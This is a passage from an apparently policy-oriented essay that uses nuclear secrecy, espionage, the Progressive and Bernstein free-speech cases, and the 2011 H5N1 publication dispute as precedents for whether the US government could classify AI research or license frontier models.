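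Quist thinks the German program might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American results. That seems plausible, but withholding the graphite paper would have achieved little if the German measurements had been right, and the Americans could not have known they would be wrong. Even with the American results, Germany would still have had to build the reactors. Hatz reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts, found at best limited or ambiguous success, though she thought the campaign had probably contributed to later censorship mechanisms and made physicists more aware of how others could use their research.

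Even so, this may be the best case for secrecy on its own, since no uranium embargo or treaty helped keep those papers out of print. The conditions were unusually favorable because the field was small, several of its leading figures had fled fascism, and the authors kept the credit for their discoveries.

### Espionage at Los Alamos

The Army's secrecy during the Manhattan Project was far stricter, but Soviet intelligence got through it. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic project, described a new batch of stolen material as about 3,000 pages long, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. After the war, a Soviet physicist joined the department that handled this material and found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British mission, supplied a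 diagram and detailed description of the first American bomb.

In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie examines what the Soviet Union gained from the documents Fuchs gave it. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design, but decided it would be safer to copy one that had worked. They still took four years from receiving the documents to their first test in 1949, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb team, said the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. He had an obvious interest in crediting his own team, but the four-year timeline is documented.

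Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program one or two years. Any such figure is a guess about how the program would have gone without spies, and espionage was not its only source of help. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible, and in 1945 the Soviet government turned a modest research effort into a top priority. That year the US government also published the Smyth Report, a fairly detailed history of the American project, which disclosed that the Americans had produced both plutonium and enriched uranium. This helped the Soviets concentrate on plutonium first without worrying that they had picked the wrong material. They also had to create a nuclear industry. If producing plutonium was the slowest step, even perfect bomb drawings would have saved little time.

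The movement of people may have mattered more. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* cites analysts who thought German scientists had sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by perhaps as much as five to ten years. That seems high for a program that produced its first bomb in four years, although the estimate includes the Germans' work on centrifuges, which came later.

Toby Ord, another of the writers Hatz reviews, argues that even if AI companies had security as good as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A leading company would then have little time for safety research before the others caught up.

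### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, one of the two main US centers of nuclear weapons design, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. "Nth country" was the analysts' term for whichever state would get the bomb next. The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Pipkorn and David Dobson. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory.

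The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that the physicists could read only publicly available literature, although they could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. They still needed full nuclear clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the members' facial expressions could not give them hints.

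The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists, working part-time, took nearly three years and put in about three person-years. They completed their design in late 1966 and submitted it to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned whether it would have worked only after a final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

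By the mid-1960s, secrecy could not prevent a small, capable group from producing a credible bomb design on paper. The three physicists had an advantage over the wartime scientists because they knew that a bomb was possible and could draw on two decades of published research. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not and pointed out that these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

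The experiment stopped well short of building a weapon. The physicists did not have to produce any plutonium, which an appendix to the report identified as the major expense. A reactor and processing plants would have cost an estimated $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. Experienced American designers also judged the physicists' work at the end. A real Nth country would have had no one to confirm that its design was sound, and might have spent years on tests to find out.

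### Tacit knowledge

Three young physicists designed a bomb from public sources in three years, while the Soviet Union needed four to build one from stolen plans. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building took longer because making a working weapon requires knowledge that plans do not contain. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it. People learn this kind of skill by practice, usually alongside someone who has it, and it can disappear if everyone stops practicing.

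The basic physics of the atomic bomb was in fairly good shape from the start, but the engineering turned out to be much harder than the physicists had assumed. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

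MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers said that computer models were only approximations and that they relied on judgment built up over years of tests. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried and failed to put what he knew into a classified textbook.

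Designers had a motive to stress the importance of tacit knowledge, since a ban on nuclear testing was under discussion and they could argue that their skills would decay without tests. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their models.

Later bomb programs had better information than the first, but MacKenzie's chronology suggests that they did not go much faster. This is a third kind of evidence that written knowledge is not enough to build a bomb.

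| Country | Start of program | First test | Knowledge of earlier designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Stolen diagram and description |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some shredded but legible Soviet notes |

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. Britain still took five years to produce a bomb, partly because it had fewer resources than the United States and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The 1946 Act had also ended cooperation, so the British had to repeat experiments whose detailed results they had left behind in New Mexico. In this case, American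 secrecy law probably did slow an ally's nuclear program.

More recent cases look similar. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested, yet Pakistan took several years to master the technology. Iraq searched the open literature, spent heavily and bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies, but after roughly fifteen years it still had no bomb in 1991. A shortage of skilled people and Israel's 1981 bombing of its reactor held it back.

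MacKenzie and Spinardi draw only cautious conclusions from this. Nearly all these countries had to produce fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb, while they worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Relevant skills can also come from civil nuclear power and other industries. Most known programs were meant to produce reliable arsenals, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a group satisfied with a crude device would need less expertise.

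If they are even partly right, leaks did less damage than governments feared, because whoever received the documents still had years of work to do. Keeping the documents secret would also have delayed other countries less than governments hoped. Controls on people, such as rules about who may work where and with whom, may have mattered more than controls on documents.

### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, which separates the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Secrecy about information and scarcity of material are hardest to tell apart in the case of centrifuges, because a country that learns to build them can make its own bomb material.

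The US government recognized early that gas centrifuges posed a proliferation risk. In 1954 it ruled against Brazil's attempt to buy them from West Germany, according to the National Security Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. In a February 1960 report, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, an Atomic Energy Commission official warned that the technology could put enriched uranium within reach of as many as 20 to 30 countries. Another early study, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, though foreign help would speed up the work.

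By then much of the knowledge was already spreading. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe how Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, made an important improvement to the centrifuge there. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, and he described it in an unclassified report in 1960. The government then classified the field, which barred Zippe, as a foreigner, from continuing his work in the United States.

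The best-known theft was from Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for it in the Netherlands when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. He copied centrifuge blueprints, went home, and used the designs and his European business contacts to build the plant that supplied Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed atmosphere at the centrifuge plant in Almelo. The building had a snack shop, workers without full clearance routinely passed through, and nobody found it odd to see Khan there with a notebook.

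In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign assistance. This casts doubt on whether better security at one company could have stopped a whole chain of nuclear programs. Jenkins, a former British ambassador, summarizes Kemp's article in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* and reports that thirteen of the twenty states that had built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a different figure from the same article, fourteen countries that acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. The two figures may measure different things, but both suggest that most of these states managed without much help.

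The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* takes nearly the opposite view of Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea. It says they could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit foreign procurement. Both accounts could be mostly right, because they cover different groups of countries. Kemp's count includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and never built a bomb, while the presentation concentrates on countries that raised fears of a weapons program. Theft and smuggling may have mattered a good deal for that smaller group, the countries that secrecy was supposed to stop.

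Kemp would probably reply that those countries took a shortcut they didn't need, a claim that is hard to test. Iran received Khan's blueprints and components in 1987, yet it was still building its plants when outsiders exposed the program in 2002.

### Secrecy, material and politics

Politics best explains why so few states have nuclear weapons now. If thirteen countries could enrich uranium without outside help and most of them have no bomb, neither ignorance nor a lack of material can be stopping them. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most capable countries seem satisfied with having the option. Many have security and economic ties with countries like the United States that building weapons would put at risk. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. He counted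 only nine members known or suspected to have broken that promise with secret nuclear work, and he reported that seven of them abandoned it well short of a weapon.

The scarcity of fissile material explains more about the early decades than secrecy does. During the war, building the reactors at Hanford in Washington State took a workforce that peaked at 45,000 people. Few countries could have afforded anything similar, however much their physicists knew. Kemp thinks the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation. These views are closer than they seem, since a terrorist group or a poorly organized state may be unable to produce the material even if a competent government could by spending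 enough money.

Secrecy's own contribution was smaller and less certain. It probably kept useful results from German physicists and made the British and some later programs repeat work that had already been done. Kemp, who wants policy to rely less on technology controls, accepts that they help limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and can add to the difficulties of badly run programs, such as Libya's. Each of these delays lasted perhaps a few years. Delays can be valuable if governments use the time, as diplomats did when they negotiated the treaty. But nobody can tell from this record how many nuclear states there would have been if the designs had been public.

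The effects of secrecy and scarce material are hard to separate, partly because methods of enriching uranium were themselves Restricted Data. Some of the apparent scarcity may therefore have resulted from classification. The record supports Vermeer's view that control of physical assets did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at least until the 1970s. It gives less support to the idea that controlling information achieved nothing.

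### The costs

Secrecy also harmed the weapons program itself. Quist records that the strict "need to know" rule significantly delayed the Manhattan Project at least once. The rule also allegedly came close to causing an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge. The secretary of the civilian research body that first adopted the rule later said that applying it so rigidly had been unnecessary.

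Over-classification is easy to see in the records of the Nth Country Experiment. The experiment depended on the physicists using only public sources, yet Energy Department reviewers withheld every bibliographical entry for those sources. They also seem to have cut from one report the reasons for a design choice that they had released in another. The National Security Archive has appealed some of the cuts, although it agrees that weapon design information deserves special protection. Reviewers have little reason to risk releasing something, since a mistake could be serious and permanent, while historians and the public bear the consequences of withholding too much.

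Secrecy also kept the public out of some major decisions. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. James Conant and others wrote that such a weapon should never be produced, and Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The government went ahead and did not declassify the advisers' report until 1974. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues argue in *Born Secret* (1981) that a public debate might have delayed the decision and made an international ban possible. They grant that secrecy can slow the spread of weapons, but note that it did not stop Soviet scientists from recognizing that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

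Stalin probably would not have accepted a ban, and DeVolpi and colleagues were not neutral, since they had helped the defense in the *Progressive* case. It is harder to dismiss their narrower complaint that, for 25 years, Americans could not read some of the best-informed arguments against one of their government's most important weapons decisions.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organizations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. Their main example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons early support for the plan faded, along with Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty and domestic political maneuvering.

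## The Progressive and Bernstein: court limits on controlling private information

Most of the people who kept America's nuclear secrets had agreed to do so, usually in return for a job, a contract or a permit. The government has much less certain power over someone who made no such agreement and worked the information out independently. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including technical writing. Two lawsuits tested how far that protection goes. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article about the hydrogen bomb, and in 1995 a mathematics student sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program.

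Both cases were about prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it is published. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that applies this doctrine to AI, distinguishes two kinds. A "classic" prior restraint forbids publication, for example by court order. An "administrative" one requires people to get a license first. American courts treat both as worse than punishing speech afterwards, because a punishment has to wait for a trial and appeals, while a restraint takes effect at once.

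A classic prior restraint is almost always unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troop ships. The modern test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must prove publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but later judges have relied on his wording. A licensing rule is more likely to survive, but officials must decide quickly and by clear standards, applicants must be able to go to court promptly, and the government must generally justify any refusal.

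### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, had a circulation of about 40,000 in the late 1970s. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article on government secrecy. DeVolpi and colleagues report that Morland, a former air force captain, had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums. His article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors thought the secret's mystique mainly kept the public out of the debate, and they hoped the article would dispel it.

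The magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers. One of them, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, Rathjens passed the draft to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8, 1979.

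The government accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that public facts could become secret if someone combined them in a dangerous way, and that the article contained a core of information nobody had ever published. Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading physicists, supported the government in an affidavit, saying he did not believe that scientists outside its weapons programs knew the design ideas in the manuscript. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material, that other countries already had it or could get it, and that the predicted harm was conjecture.

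In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction, an order stopping publication until a full trial. The article contained concepts that he could not find in the public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding false starts. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed.

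Warren also explained why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not settle this case. He wrote that those papers were historical and that the government had shown little harm beyond possible embarrassment. The government also had no specific statute to rely on then, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions against disclosing Restricted Data. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

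Judge Warren relied most heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly blocking publication would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This reasoning would justify many bans. Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be but said little about how likely each was, so a terrible enough outcome could outweigh free speech even if it was very improbable. The harm was also hard to call direct or immediate, because another government would have to read the article, decide to build the weapon and then spend years doing so. DeVolpi and colleagues, who reviewed a draft for the magazine, saw that it lacked the numbers a designer would need and expected any country starting from it to face a multibillion-dollar development effort. Warren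 thought the rest "may easily follow" once a country had the basic concepts, but MacKenzie and Spinardi's history of bomb programs suggests the opposite.

His worry had some basis, though. DeVolpi and colleagues admitted that the draft contained a couple of concepts new to them, although none of them had tried to work out the design. One of the four, George Stanford, warned the magazine that publication might remove some of the mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

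Warren was reluctant to issue the order and first offered mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement, telling him that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The mediation plan failed, and the injunction took effect.

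The injunction lasted about six months. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published it and several others threatened to. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied in a secret opinion that the defendants could not get permission to read.

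The government gave up after Hansen's letter appeared. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), on October 1, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. An injunction binds only the defendants and people working with them, so it could not stop others who had the same information or could work it out from the same libraries. Each attempt to suppress another document also drew more attention to the subject.

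As a result, no higher court decided the main questions: whether the government may control nuclear information that a private person has worked out alone, whether a collection of public facts can be secret, and whether speeding up another country's weapons program counts as "immediate" damage. Warren's opinion is the only one to address them directly, and it does not bind other courts.

Courts had tested other controls on private inventors even less. Over forty years, a military board asked for more than 41,000 secrecy orders on patent applications. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had reviewed whether one of these orders was appropriate, and that nobody had tested the underlying law against the First Amendment.

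### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies dominated the field for most of its history, and US intelligence agencies did not want foreign targets to have codes that the agencies could not break. But by the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users needed encryption too, and the same program could hide a terrorist's plans or a shopper's credit card number.

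The government controlled encryption through export law. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president keeps a Munitions List of military goods that exporters need a license to send abroad. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the list covered encryption software, with exceptions for cash machines and certain mass-market products. "Export" included sending a listed item abroad "in any manner", which seemed to cover posting a program on the internet. It also included disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States.

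Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, a common kind of program that turns data into a code of fixed length. He thought this absurd, because anyone could easily build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to make that point. Snuffle took up less than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

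In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish the program and an academic paper about it. Officials told him that the program was a munition. He asked again in 1993, listing five items separately. They replied that all five were munitions, so he had good reason to think that the paper was one too. They cleared the paper only in June 1995, four months after he sued.

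Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, the first time a court had said so. In December she held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked the necessary procedural safeguards. The government had argued that it cared about what the software did and had no interest in suppressing ideas. She answered that an official with enough discretion can block or delay speech whatever the purpose of the rule.

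By then President Clinton had moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules. Officials had 90 days to decide on a license but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a denial in court. The rules covered encryption code on a floppy disk but not the same code printed in a book. Patel struck them down in August 1997, and the government appealed.

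In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The three judges, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999), disagreed mainly about what source code is for. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which trained people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Betty Fletcher, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She rejected the argument that the code lost its protection because it could also make a computer do something. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give the government control over speech.

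Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was mainly a tool. He reasoned that most people who acquired it wanted to protect their messages, not to discuss the code, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. He accepted that Bernstein himself might have a valid claim but would not have struck down the whole rule. Myron Bright sided with Fletcher but conceded that Nelson had a point, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

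Fletcher kept the ruling narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and in a footnote she declined to say whether object code deserves any protection, because Snuffle did not involve it.

The ruling lasted less than five months. The week after the decision, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that it would force the government to rethink its encryption policy if it stood, but called that "a huge 'if'". On September 30, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* because a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption first, and in April 2000 the appeals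 court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that even the new rules were too strict, but in 2003 Patel held that he no longer had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue.

People often cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but no appeals ruling in the case survives. Two other appeals courts soon held, in *Junger* (2000) and *Corley* (2001), that the First Amendment covers code but that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

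The lawsuit was one of several pressures on the government. Online businesses needed encryption to protect payments, and American software companies wanted to sell secure products abroad. By 2000 the controls were costing American companies business while doing little to keep published code away from foreigners. Anyone overseas could buy a book of encryption code and type it in, and officials were worried enough about this to reserve the right to restrict printed code that readers could easily scan.

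Encryption controls are the nearest earlier case of control over general-purpose software, and on the whole the government lost. But Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, was a few pages of text that he wanted everyone to read, and any computer could run a finished version. A frontier model is a very large file that its developer usually wants to keep private, so the failure of encryption controls is probably more relevant to models that companies publish than to those they use only internally.

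### The proposal to classify AI research

Alex Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined two ways for the US government to restrict dangerous AI. One is a licensing system that would require government approval to train or release powerful models. The other would classify sensitive AI research, using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Mark and Scher call both policies sound but don't say that either should be a priority. They ask whether courts would uphold the policies.

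Mark and Scher begin with algorithms, the procedures that developers use to train and run models. People write these in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, as Patel and Fletcher thought it protected Snuffle. Protection may be weaker for a company's algorithms than for a professor's, because Bernstein was working in an academic setting.

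Mark and Scher think that model weights are probably unprotected. They reason that nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters individually, and that the numbers serve as instructions for a machine and convey nothing to a person. They compare weights to object code, which they say the appeals court in *Bernstein* declined to protect. This misreads the opinion, in which Fletcher expressly took no position on object code. The court also later withdrew the opinion.

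The conclusion may still be right, but it needs a different argument. Fletcher's majority protected source code because cryptographers had testified that they used it to exchange ideas. AI researchers could give similar testimony, since they sometimes publish weights so that others can examine a model and check their results. A court might still follow Nelson and reject this argument because most people who download a model want to use it.

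Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech, even if the model distorts what the person meant. They doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker. The Supreme Court gave corporations speech rights because they are associations of people, which a model is not.

Mark and Scher then argue that classifying AI research would lead to classic prior restraints. Classification alone does not stop anyone from publishing, as the Pentagon Papers showed, so the government would have to go to court to enforce it. It would then have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage, which Mark and Scher concede would be difficult. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. AI agents have since broken into real computer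 systems, but that is far from a catastrophe, and the government would also have to tie the danger to a particular research paper. Mark and Scher therefore advise against blanket bans on research.

Mark and Scher think that licensing the release of models should be easier to defend. If a court decided that the rule targeted certain content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban that kept a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that the organizations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher find some encouragement in this ruling, inferring that future harms can justify some limits on speech. They expect judges to find the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons more convincing than the threat of losing control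 over AI.

Finally, Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. No agency has general authority over what AI models can do. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an executive order on AI, a risky basis for restricting models because it is meant to secure supplies for national defense.

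They may have overstated this point, since the June 2026 order to Anthropic rested on existing export-control law. But classifying a whole field of research would be a much larger step and would probably need Congress to act.

A new law would not solve the problem of speed. Before an agency can issue a major rule, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time spent writing the rule and answering comments. Collecting information from companies requires a separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take 208 days, but their total omits the final 60-day review in their own list of steps and should be 268.

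Agencies can sometimes skip public comment, for instance when a rule concerns military or foreign affairs or when they have "good cause". Courts accepted a good-cause claim for a 2003 rule that let officials revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, a judge blocked the government's mask mandate for travelers, partly because the agency had improperly claimed good cause. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these procedures.

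This fits badly with the rest of their argument. They expect courts to uphold licensing because officials would apply clear standards, but they also want an agency that can change its standards quickly and with little outside review. Judges Patel and Fletcher ruled against the Commerce Department's encryption rules largely because the rules gave officials too much discretion. Congress could reduce the problem by writing firm deadlines and a right of appeal into the law, but lasting criteria would be harder to write for a technology that changes every few months.

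Classifying research also raises practical problems. Much of the science behind current models is already public, and Warren granted the injunction only because he found concepts in Morland's article that were not public. Mark and Scher acknowledge that people can do and share AI research on personal computers, which makes enforcement much harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Secrecy could also discourage useful work. The court in *Bernstein* had evidence that some people in the encryption field had begun to censor themselves for fear of upsetting the officials who issued licenses. Researchers who try to make AI safer often use the same methods as those who make it more powerful, so a broad rule would probably slow both kinds of work.

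### Rules for internal use

A law on internal use can avoid most of these problems because it does not have to stop anyone from publishing. Suppose Congress required companies to test a new model before using it to help build the next one, or limited which employees could use it. The companies and their researchers could still say and publish whatever they liked about the model.

In *Bernstein*, Fletcher applied a Supreme Court test under which people can challenge a licensing rule as a whole only if it has "a close enough nexus to expression". The Court gave building permit laws as an example of laws without that connection. An official might use a permit to punish a newspaper that wants to build a printing plant, but the general risk of censorship is small. Permission to run a model on a company's own servers looks more like a building permit than a license to publish. Fletcher also distinguished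 controls on scientific ideas from controls on encryption products, and Nelson would have allowed the government to regulate code as a tool. They disagreed about Snuffle, but on this reasoning both might have accepted a rule about running a model internally.

Some free-speech problems would remain. Engineers exchange ideas inside a company, and Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover commercial research to some degree. The encryption rules counted a conversation with a foreign national in the United States as an export. A similar rule for AI could restrict what an engineer may tell a foreign colleague in the same office. Reporting duties raise another issue, because the Constitution also limits the government's power to make people speak. Confidential reports to a regulator are probably easier to defend than compulsory public statements.

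A company that objected to limits on internal use would probably rely more on its property rights. Mark and Scher expect that the government would normally have to give a developer notice and a hearing before revoking a license, although courts have let officials act first in emergencies, such as to seize diseased food. They recommend that Congress specify when a developer becomes entitled to use a model, and that licenses expire unless the developer renews them. A company might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment for money it had spent on a model it could no longer use. Mark and Scher do not analyze that claim, but if it succeeded, the government could keep the restriction but would have to compensate the company.

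## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the attempt to withhold their methods

Biology has no legal category like Restricted Data. When two research groups wrote papers in 2011 about making bird flu more contagious, the US government asked them and their journals to leave out the methods, but the request was not binding. Within months the government's advisers changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012 with the methods included.

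The virus was H5N1, a strain of bird flu. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, it began infecting people in 1997, and by February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. Nearly all of these people had caught it from poultry. Health officials feared that it might evolve to spread easily between people, but nobody knew whether it could.

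The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to find out whether bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. Both groups produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*.

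### The board's first recommendation

The government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises federal agencies on research that people could misuse. The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH announced the recommendation on December 20, 2011.

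The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the announcement, along with an article in which board members gave their reasons. They feared that the details would help a person, organization or government develop a similar virus, and they judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They also thought publishing the conclusion alone would provide much of the benefit, since governments could begin to prepare once they knew that H5N1 could adapt to mammals.

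Board members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the same board, the NSABB, had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus, according to its *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). The journals' editors said they would consider leaving out data only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the full results could still get them. The government started looking for a way to give them access.

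On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended. They stopped trying to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals and stopped experimenting with the viruses that already did. Other H5N1 research continued.

### Geneva and the reversal

The WHO had a diplomatic reason to worry about the dispute. In 2011 its member states finished negotiating an agreement under which countries with outbreaks share their flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research. The two groups had used virus material from Vietnam and Indonesia. Withholding the results from the countries that had supplied the viruses would have been hard to defend.

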